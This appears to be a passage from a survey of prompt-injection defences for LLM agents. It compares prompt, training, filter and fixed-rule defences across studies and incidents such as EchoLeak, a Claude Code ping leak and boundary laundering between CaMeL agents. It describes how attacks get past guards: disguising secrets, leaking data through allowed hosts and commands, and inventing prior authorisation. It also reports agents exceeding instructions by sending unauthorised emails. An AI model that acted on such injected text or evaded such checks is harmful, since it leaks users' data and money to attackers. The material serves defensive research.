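### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues ran one of the few independent adaptive tests of an out-of-band defence. They put Progent around an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used the same model to write Progent's policies. They tested the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, pairing each task with every attacker goal in that environment.

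Their adaptive attack targeted the part of Progent that relies on a language model. It presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step to try to get the model to add a permission for it. Progent's developers had tested similar attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
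|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The figures are averages over three runs, which agreed closely. The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall.

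The adaptive attack may have failed against Progent simply because it was a poor attack. The researchers suspect that its milder wording, chosen to reassure the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. They could have checked by trying the attack on an undefended agent, but the study doesn't include that condition. If the attack also failed there, its failure against Progent would be very weak evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks.

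The sample is also small. Pairing eight tasks with Slack's five attacker goals gives 40 cases, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% is two or three cases per run. Running the same cases three times shows that the result is repeatable, but adds no new tasks.

With Progent, the agent completed 40% fewer tasks on average and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the workspace environment, where no attack had succeeded even without Progent, the share of tasks completed fell from 56.3% to 28.5%.

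The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. The agent was weak, and they tried only one attack template, didn't use gradients, and didn't look for harmful actions that the policy already allowed. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Its authors also work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools on the same principle, so they have an interest in the result. They say the result is consistent with the idea that fixed enforcement is harder to beat, but doesn't establish it.

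### The same theft against different placements

A fairer comparison would try one attack on defences in several places, as *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) does in a deliberately simple setting. An agent holds a secret token and has instructions to send it only to one trusted site. It reads a web page that the attacker controls, then takes a single action. The token is fake, and the tools only record what the agent tries to do. An attack succeeds if the agent leaks the token after reading the poisoned page but not after reading a clean version.

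#### Rewording the request

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack. The researchers then tried the same theft but described the secret so that it looked like a technical detail the request needed. With the two most effective descriptions, GPT-4o leaked the secret every time.

Five paraphrases of one successful attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. The researchers calculated that an attacker who tried three of the five at random would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But 13 attacks that they wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. Because a working attack is much easier to vary than to invent, sharing one helps other attackers a lot.

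Removing the instruction to keep the secret raised GPT-4o's leak rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%. The model apparently treated the reworded attempt to steal the secret as part of its task, rather than weighing it against that instruction.

#### Comparing the defences

The main comparison used a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
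| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channels for instructions and outside content | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| List of permitted destinations | 0% |
| Planner that never sees the page, reader that never sees the secret | 0% |

Rahman and Kim don't rank the first three. Each figure comes from one run, and two identical runs with GPT-4o gave 31.9% and 40.0%. SecAlign blocked all 20 attempts at a simple injection of the type it was trained for, so the researchers probably installed it correctly, but its training didn't carry over to an agent guarding a secret.

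The zeros follow from the designs. If software refuses every destination except one, the agent can't send the secret anywhere else, and a reader that doesn't have the secret can't reveal it. The test confirms this, but it was unlikely to produce any other result. It also leaves out much of what makes real systems hard to defend, because its agent can take only one action and so can't spread a secret over several requests or try again after a refusal.

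Usefulness is also easier to preserve in this setting, because the plan for summarising a page doesn't depend on what the page contains. The planner and reader still produced an acceptable summary in nine of ten clean trials. The list of destinations would block any legitimate request to an unlisted site.

#### Guards that read the content

The researchers also built guards that searched outgoing requests for the secret. The first looked for the exact text, so an attacker could get past it by having the model disguise the secret. Across plain and disguised attempts, the secret leaked 56.7% of the time with no guard and 50.0% with this one. A second guard could undo the disguises the researchers had anticipated, and it cut the rate to zero. That guard failed in every trial when they then tried a simple letter-substitution cipher it hadn't been written to decode.

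This guard was ordinary code with fixed rules and ran outside the model, but it still failed because it had to recognise something whose form the attacker could choose. The list of destinations doesn't have this weakness. Whether a check has to interpret the attacker's text therefore seems to matter more than where the check runs.

Some of the content-reading defences did well. A separate model, told exactly what kinds of theft to look for, flagged all 80 reworded pages and none of the clean ones. A broader instruction to GPT-4o, forbidding it to transmit the token "in any form", stopped all 120 attacks. When the researchers replaced that phrase with a list of specific forbidden acts, the leak rate rose to 48.8%. But nobody designed attacks against the detector or the broad instruction, and the results in *The Attacker Moves Second* are a reason not to assume that either would withstand such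 attacks.

ChatGPT resisted attack in all 48 valid trials, although the same kind of attack had worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The researchers couldn't tell which safeguard was responsible, or whether ChatGPT was running the same model.

### Static results that seem to disagree

*INFUSE*, from October 2026, appears to contradict much of this. Its agents debug programs, organise files and set up software through a command line. The paper compares defences on a subset of tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeeded.

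| Defence | Average attack success on the high-risk subset |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard or Qwen Guard | about 44% |
| Rewriting outside content in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Marking where outside content begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Stronger instructions | 14.3% |

In the best and simplest defence, the software put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else and repeated this after every result. But prompt sandwiching, a similar defence, failed 95% of the time in the 2025 tests with Gemini.

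The difference lies in the attacks, because those in *INFUSE* are fixed and nobody rewrote them after seeing the new instructions. A reminder that defeats a known list of texts can still fail against an attacker who has hundreds of attempts to find one that works.

Meta SecAlign is the clearest example because both teams tested its 70-billion-parameter version. Static attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time in *INFUSE* and 5% in the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues. The search reached 96% on the same AgentDojo cases. The low figures measure how well the model resists attacks already in circulation, which matters because many real attackers will copy published ones.

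The comparison in *INFUSE* is incomplete because it tested the three prompt-based defences on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models. The two guard models were built to moderate chats and may be poorly suited to instructions buried in a configuration file. Stronger instructions raised one Gemini model's task completion rate by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9.

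#### Progent and CaMeL at the command line

Defences based on fixed rules did poorly in the same benchmark. The researchers built command-line versions of Progent and CaMeL and tested each on five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, they couldn't distinguish the attack success rate from the rate with no defence. In the tenth, the Progent version coincided with an increase in the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 6.5% to 27.1%. The Progent version also cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data.

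The researchers limit their conclusion to these adaptations of Progent and CaMeL. Progent expects structured tool calls with named arguments, but the adapted version had to split free-form commands into parts and judge each one. The adapted CaMeL kept the idea of a policy that outside content can't change, but not the interpreter that tracks where every value came from. The result is therefore a warning about installing such rules on an agent that can run any command, but weak evidence about the original systems.

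The scoring may also understate the benefit. A language model judged each run and counted the agent as compromised if the injection had influenced its actions or decisions. An agent could therefore count as compromised for attempting a theft, even if the policy blocked it and nothing left the computer. That measure suits training, but a fair test of an out-of-band defence has to consider the consequences of the attack.

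#### Moving the agent to another runtime

The researchers also took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model, task and attack the same. The attack succeeded again in 102 cases (22.4%). The success rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5 Nano in Codex to 35.7% for a Gemini model in Claude Code.

The runtime evidently makes a large difference, and a success rate from one agent program may not apply to another. But 22.4% isn't an attack success rate for Claude Code or Codex, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had already worked in the first program. Some that failed there might have succeeded in Claude Code or Codex. The researchers also didn't revise the attacks for the new programs, which an adaptive attacker would do first.

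### Tasks that change along the way

Fixed rules seem to work best when an agent can plan everything in advance. The AgentDyn benchmark tests them on less predictable tasks, where agents often have to revise their plans. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its results showed that Progent and CaMeL had trouble assigning suitable policies in realistic tasks and blocked too much legitimate work.

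When ROPE's developers compared defences on the same benchmark, their agent completed very few tasks with Progent and none with CaMeL. Developers who loosen the rules to make such an agent useful again also let an attacker do more. The looser version is the one to test against adaptive attacks, because it is the one people would use.

### The results by layer

The table covers prompt injection only. Each result gives the attack success rate without the defence and then with it.

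| Layer | Defence | Attack | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spotlighting | Adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 99% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt | Stronger instructions | Static | Five models | 58.2% → 14.3% | *INFUSE* |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Adaptive search | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Static | Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6% → 7.8% | *INFUSE* |
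| Training | SecAlign | Reworded by hand | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% → 32.5% | Rahman and Kim |
| Input filter | PIGuard | Adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Input filter | Llama Guard or Qwen Guard | Static | Five models | 58.2% → about 44% | *INFUSE* |
| Outgoing content | Search for the secret | Unseen encoding | GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | Rahman and Kim |
| Tool-call rules | Progent | One adaptive template | Qwen2.5 7B | 25.8% (static attack) → 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |
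| Tool-call rules | Command-line Progent and CaMeL | Static | Five models | No clear reduction | *INFUSE* |
| Planner | Planner and reader split | Reworded by hand | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% → 0% | Rahman and Kim |
| Network | List of permitted destinations | Reworded by hand | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% → 0% | Rahman and Kim |

The last figure in each result is a poor basis for ranking the defences, because the test conditions and the definitions of success differ. Progent's 2.6% comes from a weak model and a single handwritten template, while PIGuard's 71% comes from a capable model and up to 800 attempts per case. *INFUSE* counts cases where the agent goes along with the attacker, the AgentDojo tests count completed actions, and *The Framing Gap* counts attempts to send the secret to the wrong place.

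Comparisons within one study are safer, and they support two conclusions fairly well. In-band defences that looked strong against static attacks usually failed when the attacker adapted to them, and a rule that doesn't read the attacker's text can't fail because of how that text is worded. These comparisons don't show how often a complete out-of-band system would fail in realistic work.

### The experiment that is missing

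To find out, researchers would have to attack several out-of-band defences, such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, with at least as much effort as went into the 2025 study's attacks on twelve defences. The agents should use capable current models, which can carry out complicated attacks as well as complicated tasks.

The test tasks should be designed as carefully as the attacks. Many of them should require the agent to choose its next step based on something it has read, because in tasks that don't, a plan fixed in advance defeats most attacks by design. The policies should be loose enough for the agent to do most of its legitimate work, and the researchers should publish how much it completes.

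Narisetty and colleagues propose tests in which attackers know the full policy and try optimised text, false information about where data came from, and messages that persuade the user to approve an action. The testers would also count how often the system asks for approval, since a defence can look strong by passing every difficult decision to the user. A search with hundreds of attempts per case and a contest with prizes would make the results comparable with the earlier ones. Testers should also run every attack against an undefended agent to show that the attack works.

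The 2025 search used 80 scenarios. Even if attackers failed in all of them, and the scenarios were independent, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

The researchers should record successful attacks that break the policy separately from those that stay within it. If any attack gets the agent to take a forbidden action, the enforcement has failed, and out-of-band defences are easier to beat than their supporters believe. If every successful attack uses only permitted actions, the enforcement has held, and the remaining weakness is in what the policy allows.

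## What an attacker can still do through permitted actions

Supporters of fixed rules aim to prevent prohibited actions and information flows, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states this goal explicitly. Critics reply that many attacks can succeed through permitted actions alone. For example, an agent can send an authorised payment to the wrong person or tell the user something false in an ordinary reply.

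### The altered invoice

Suppose the assistant fixed its plan before it opened the inbox, and the plan contains one authorised payment to a plumber. An attacker can try to redirect that payment without changing the plan, either by sending a forged invoice from their own address or by breaking into the plumber's email account and changing the bank account number on the real invoice.

The table shows how several kinds of rule would handle the number if the invoice is for $300 and the user has never paid this plumber before.

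| Rule | Real invoice | Forged invoice from a stranger's address | Altered invoice from the plumber's own address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the payment tool | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Allow payments up to $500 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Require trusted arguments (FIDES), or permission from everyone who influenced the payment (Conflux) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Allow saved payees and ask about others (CaMeL) | Asks | Asks | Asks |
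| Require a number from the plumber's authenticated address (ROPE) | Pays | Refuses | Pays |

None of these rules allows payment of the real invoice while blocking the other two. ROPE comes closest because it uses a fact that the stranger can't forge, but it also allows payment to an attacker who controls the plumber's mailbox. The software can't tell the real invoice from the altered one because they differ only in the account number, and it has nothing to compare that number with.

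CaMeL prompts the user for approval because she may have another source of information, such as the plumber's phone number. If she only compares the number on her screen with the one in the email, the two will match and her approval will add no protection.

The same problem affects values other than account numbers. Willison quotes an example from CaMeL's developers in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document that Bob requested, and the meeting notes contain both his address and the document's name. The developers show how an attacker could change the address, but someone who can edit the notes could also change the document's name. A rule about recipients would then let the wrong file go to Bob's real address, unless another rule limited who may read that file.

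### Harmful arguments to allowed tools

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone without authority can get it to use its own authority on their behalf. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) applies the idea to websites that connect a language model to older software. In one documented case, a chatbot could run any command on any table of a database. A visitor with no access to the database could ask in plain English for the whole table of users, and the model would turn the request into a valid query.

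A policy that allows the chatbot to query the database would allow that query too. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that acts on its output without checking it, rather than creating the underlying weakness. The remedy here is mostly ordinary engineering, since a database account that can only read job listings can't read the table of users.

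Other tools are harder to narrow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Devin, a coding agent with a tool that puts a test website online. A malicious web page got Devin to start a server containing all its files and then use the tool to make the server public. The paper suggests limiting the tool to a safe range of network ports, but notes that the right range may depend on the task.

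Sometimes an attack uses only actions that look normal on their own. In an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, text on GitHub led the agent to a site where the user was logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details and pasted them into the attacker's page. A browser agent has to click, copy and paste, so a rule about individual actions could stop the theft only by forbidding ordinary work. A rule about information flow could forbid just the transfer of personal details to the attacker's page. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure of secure information flow in every one.

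### A leak through an allowed command

Claude Code's leak through the ping command, one of those eleven, shows how hard it is to tell whether a command is safe. Ping seemed harmless enough to run without approval, but the address lookup it makes first could carry stolen data to the attacker.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands. Embrace The Red, the blog that disclosed the flaw, reports in *Claude Code* that Anthropic fixed it in early June 2025. Users with automatic updates received the fix, and Anthropic later forced the remaining users off the old versions.

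*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies two principles that were violated. One was least privilege, because the agent could run any shell command with any arguments at any time, which was more access than it needed. The other was secure information flow, because the contents of a private file reached an unknown domain.

Narrowing the list of permitted commands applies the principle of least privilege, but whoever maintains the list has to know every side effect of every command on it. An information-flow rule could instead have labelled the key file as private and cut off network access, including address lookups, once the agent had read the file. That would have stopped the leak even if nobody had thought about how ping works, but it would also have blocked legitimate network requests later in the session.

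### A leak through an allowed host

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. They called the attack EchoLeak. An outsider only had to send the employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, instructions in it could make Copilot put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

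Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier for injected instructions | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It missed an alternative way of writing a link |
| The need for the user to click a link | Browsers load images without a click |
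| A list of hosts that images could come from | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address on request |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

The last safeguard failed even though it was a fixed rule and the browser enforced it correctly. Its list of permitted sites kept the browser from contacting the attacker's server, but the list included Teams, and Teams contacted the server instead. The list of destinations in *The Framing Gap* stopped every attack partly because its one permitted site didn't forward requests. Microsoft's list had dozens of entries, many of which covered whole families of sites, so it could have worked only if every service on those sites was safe.

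In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) names least privilege as the principle that failed. An email from outside the company should not have been able to direct the model to the company's internal data. The Teams service also violated complete mediation, because data could leave through it without being checked against the list.

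Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in May 2025 and said it knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the alternative links and embedded images from outside content. The patches also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Removing the links closes one route. Excluding outside messages restores the missing boundary, but Copilot may then ignore emails that the employee needs.

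Copilot's history suggests that closing individual routes isn't enough. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack that hid inbox data in a link as invisible characters and needed the user to click it. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024, six months before Aim Security found the new route.

ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, also shows why it matters where a check runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or her company's monitoring. A network rule on her computer couldn't have blocked it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the paper doesn't treat the case as evidence of attacks on the public.

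### Misleading text

An attacker can also change what the assistant tells the user without interfering with its tools. If the stranger's email leads the assistant to report that the plumber has a new bank account, the user may make the payment herself. Her bank will accept it, and no rule on the assistant's actions will apply. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals.

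An attack can affect people who never received the attacker's message. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a record that an attacker adds to a database of job postings. When other people later ask the site's chatbot about jobs, the record can cause it to answer that there are none. The chatbot takes only permitted actions, reading the table and answering users' questions.

Software that tracks provenance could show which emails a statement came from, so the user would at least know that the new account number came from an unfamiliar address. But she still wouldn't know whether the statement was true, and few people will check the source of every sentence in a summary. Detecting the falsehood requires judgement, as does recognising a harmful answer from a jailbroken chatbot.

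### Tasks that have to use outside content

Many defences keep outside content from influencing an agent's decisions, but some tasks require the agent to make decisions based on that content. For example, if an agent adds meetings to a calendar from email requests, the senders have to be able to influence the calendar.

FIDES can limit that influence but can't remove it. The usual alternative is to ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker may deceive the user too. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks a system can secure.

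*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests letting an agent do more when the software can authenticate the source of a text. For example, it might follow signed documentation for a service but ignore the same instructions on an anonymous web page. The paper warns that a signature proves where a text came from, but not that it is safe or correct. The altered invoice from the plumber's own mailbox would have passed this check.

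### Side channels in CaMeL

Even a system that labels every value can leak information through what the program does. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system. One depended on an indirect link between data and actions, and the other on an error that an attacker could trigger. This simplified program illustrates the indirect kind:

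```
balance = read_bank_balance()
if balance < 1000:
    open_page("weather.example")
```

The weather site's address contains no private data, so a system that tracks only how values are copied and combined will allow the request. But if the site's owner knows about the program, they can infer from a visit that the balance is under $1,000. This gives them one bit of private information, the answer to a yes-or-no question.

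An error can reveal the same amount. Suppose a program processes a private value, fails if the value has a certain form, and otherwise contacts an outside site. If the expected request doesn't arrive, the site's owner can infer that the program failed and so learn something about the value.

Leaking one bit is often harmless, but an attacker can combine many. A series of n yes-or-no observations can distinguish up to 2^n values, so 20 well-chosen observations (2^20 = 1,048,576) are enough to identify a six-digit login code, which has a million possible values. In CaMeL, the attacker can't add branches to produce these observations, because the privileged model writes the program before any outside content is available. They need either a task whose program already contains a suitable branch or an error they can cause.

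Stricter tracking would close the indirect channel by applying the label of the condition to everything inside the branch:

readers(action) = readers(arguments) ∩ readers(condition).

Only the user may read her balance, so the software would let only her learn what the program does in a branch that depends on it, and would refuse to open the weather page there. To cover errors as well, the software would have to treat every step after a possible failure as dependent on whether the failure occurred. A program that processes a bank statement early on might be unable to contact anyone afterwards.

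Strict tracking of trust has a similar drawback. If the user asks her assistant to pay the electricity bill when an email says it is due, the payment would need approval because the decision to pay depends on an email, even if the electricity company were a saved payee and the amount were fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues add that sound handling of such cases conflicts with keeping the reference monitor small enough to verify. CaMeL's developers also discuss a timing channel, in which the time a step takes reveals something about the data, and their implementation reduces it.

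More precise labels would reduce these drawbacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes measuring how much an output reveals about each input, changing inputs to see which ones affect an action, or tracing the inputs' influence inside the model. A policy could then allow a one-bit leak but stop the program long before the twentieth such leak. These methods are still at the research stage for language models.

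### The argument from context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that these cases have a common cause. In their view, separating instructions from data is the wrong goal, though a common one, because whether an action is proper depends on its context. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the refund is proper depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

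They build on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting, using five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the parameters from information to actions:

| Parameter | Its value for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Sender | Whoever asked for the payment |
| Receiver | Whoever gets the money |
| Subject | The user, whose money is at stake |
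| Information type | A payment of a certain amount |
| Transmission principle | The authority for the payment, which is the user's request to pay her plumber |

An attacker can falsify any of these, for example by giving a false sender or falsely claiming permission. They can also leave these facts unchanged and argue that the action is justified, for example by claiming that the user will lose a client if nobody replies.

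#### The experiments

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two injection classifiers from Meta, reading only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing. Low scores are to be expected, because an email doesn't contain the information needed to check whether its recipient authorised anything.

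They then asked agents to summarise the emails but did not give them permission to reply. Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails with a false claim and 49.8% of those without one. Meta SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claims made little difference to either model, so the test mostly measured how often agents exceeded their instructions. The agents' system prompt told them to send emails when appropriate without asking the user.

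An adaptive attack raised the success rate from 0.67% with the original emails to 96.7% across 150 scenarios. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to another copy that was working as an email assistant, trying to get it to send an unauthorised email. The attacker had three separate attempts per scenario and could revise its emails for up to 15 rounds in each. The most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best emails also worked on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

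These results are strong evidence against relying on a model to decide who authorised an action. They are weaker evidence against fixed rules, because the invented message was inside an outsider's email, and the runtime can identify where that email came from. A rule that accepts permission only from the user's own messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have ignored any real permission she had given a colleague by email.

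#### What the proof establishes

The paper's theorem makes the trade-off exact. Let O be everything the agent has observed when it must decide, including the claims it has managed to verify. Suppose there are two possible situations:

- In w⁺, the action is appropriate.
- In w⁻, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is inappropriate.
- The agent observes the same thing in both, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

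The agent must then act with the same probability p in both situations. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of blocking the appropriate action is 1 − p. The two chances of error always satisfy

p + (1 − p) = 1,

so at least one of them is 50% or more. The proof of a similar limit in *Conflux* concerned defences that rely only on the model's input. This one also covers systems that verify some of the facts, and it applies equally to trained models, fixed rules and people.

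Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that every agent will face such a pair of situations. They also note that a trustworthy way to check the missing fact removes the problem. For example, if the bank could confirm that an account belonged to the plumber, the real and altered invoices would no longer look the same. They predict but don't prove that such ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

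The theorem also treats the two errors alike, although their costs may be very different. Suppose a share q of the invoices that look genuine are altered, a successful theft costs L, and refusing an honest invoice costs c. Paying is the cheaper choice on average if

qL < (1 − q)c.

If 1 in 1,000 invoices is altered and each refusal costs the user $5 worth of time, the user should let the assistant pay invoices below about $5,000 and check larger ones. A limit on the amount can be sensible even when nobody can tell an altered invoice from a genuine one.

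### The reply from defenders of fixed rules

Advocates of fixed rules can accept the theorem and try to avoid the situations it describes. In a narrow task such as handling refunds, the developer often knows the acceptable values in advance.

In an experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user authorised an agent to carry out an internal task, but the email thread also contained a request to message someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent that message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Software that enforced this rule on the email tool could have prevented the remaining 12% too.

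Someone still has to write the boundary down. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating requests from ordinary language into formal policies and checking the translation. Ideally, the user's request N and the formal policy P would agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach. If A(N) is the set of actions the user would accept and A(P) is the set the policy allows, there are two ways for them to differ:

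- **A(P) \ A(N)** contains actions that the policy allows but the user wouldn't accept. An attacker can exploit these.
- **A(N) \ A(P)** contains actions that the user would accept but the policy forbids. These are the legitimate work that the agent can't do.

Current systems that translate requests into policies typically use a language model and don't validate the result. The paper divides the unsolved problem into three parts. First, the system has to link the user's words to specific things, such as "my plumber" to one entry in her contacts. Second, it needs a reliable way to check that the policy matches the request, even though ordinary language is ambiguous and any automatic check will sometimes be wrong. Third, the program that writes the policy should come with a limit on how far the policy can depart from the request, even after the request changes.

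A verified translation would deal with badly written rules, but it wouldn't supply missing facts. The assistant could understand "pay my plumber" perfectly and still have no source for the account number except an email. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend that a model reason about the context while a separate system layer checks claims against reliable records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy matches what the user wanted. The two sides still differ on how often reliable records will exist for the facts that matter.

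### Two missing measurements

Researchers could narrow this disagreement by measuring how often attacks succeed when the attacker can use only authorised actions. Narisetty and colleagues say they will study this next. Testers would discard any attack that depends on breaking the policy and count every harmful result from the rest, including payments to the wrong account, secrets revealed through a pattern of requests, and false statements in the agent's replies. They should also report the size of each loss, since a spending limit may prevent most of the damage without changing the success rate.

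They would also need to know what share of real tasks a policy fixed in advance can cover. They could sample requests from people who use agents at work, write a policy for each before the agent reads any outside content, and record whether the agent finishes the task alone, finishes it after asking the user, or fails. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo and AgentDyn give only a rough estimate, because researchers wrote the tasks and the shares in a real office could be quite different.

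If fixed rules covered most real tasks and attackers could do little without breaking them, a person could review the few remaining cases. Developers would have to rely on a model's judgement for much of the work if the rules covered only a small share of tasks, or if attackers often succeeded without breaking them. Adaptive attacks have exposed weaknesses in that judgement.

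## How the checks themselves can be attacked

A fixed rule can stop an assistant from paying a stranger, however persuasive the stranger's email is. But the rule depends on a policy someone wrote, on labels that record where data came from, and often on a user who approves exceptions. Critics argue that attackers will target these instead, so an outside check only moves the weakness. Supporters agree, but expect the new weak points to be fewer and easier to defend.

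Rewording an email can't get a forbidden action past a gateway as long as the policy, the labels and the user's decision don't depend on that email. If any of them does, an attacker may be able to get the action through by changing the email's wording.

The three requirements for a reference monitor help to sort these attacks:

| Requirement | How an attacker defeats it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
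| Always invoked | Uses an action or a piece of data that nothing checks | Tools outside the gateway, unlabelled data, messages between agents |
| Tamper-proof | Writes to something the check trusts | Pasted text, saved memories, configuration files, training data |
| Small enough to verify | Persuades a check whose decisions nobody can fully predict | Guard models, model-written policies, human approval |

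### Actions and data that nothing checks

Developers can build Progent into an agent, where it can check all of the agent's tools. A user can also route an agent's connections through a Progent proxy, even if she can't modify the agent. Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy doesn't protect the agent's built-in tools, because calls to those tools never pass through it. The user may therefore wrongly think that Progent is checking every action.

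Labels can have similar gaps. Microsoft's version of FIDES, for example, treats unlabelled tools as trusted by default. Treating them as untrusted would be safer, but each new tool would then interrupt the agent's work until someone labelled it. Narisetty and colleagues describe the initial assignment of labels as the trusted computing base of the whole approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. They add that a gateway can't easily reconstruct missing labels, because it has access to the tools' inputs and outputs but not to how the model turned an email into a payment.

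#### Messages between agents

In some products, one agent delegates parts of a task to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's developers, examines whether such a system is secure if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

A CaMeL agent's planner works only from its user's request. When one agent calls another, however, the second treats the first as its user. The researchers exploited this in a system of three agents:

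1. The user asks the main agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants on Slack.
2. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Both agents keep the records in variables that their planners never read, so neither plan changes.
3. The main agent puts the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent's planner reads that request, including the injected instruction, as the words of its user. Its program sends the Slack message and also emails the applicants' data to the outsider.

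Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Each agent followed a plan based on a request it treated as trusted, so CaMeL worked as designed in all three, but the attack still succeeded.

They also prove that the problem is general. An agent can end up making its plan from untrusted text in any system that has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, as long as users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another. If the agent with the untrusted tool can call a second agent, some request will make it put the tool's result into the second agent's instructions. If it can't, the agent above it can call it twice and put the first answer into the second request.

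To measure the risk, the researchers divided the tools in each AgentDojo environment among two to four specialised agents, with another agent coordinating them. They ran 949 attacks per model in each condition. They set no policies on data flows, so the test covered only CaMeL's separation of plans from outside content.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | With the repair |
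|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% amounts to about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all through boundary laundering. The rate probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks, unlike the one in the three-agent demonstration, weren't designed to cross from one agent to another.

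The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. For the plumber's invoice, the main agent's call to a payment agent might look like this:

```
payment_agent(
    message   = "Pay the invoice using the values provided",
    variables = { account, amount }
)
```

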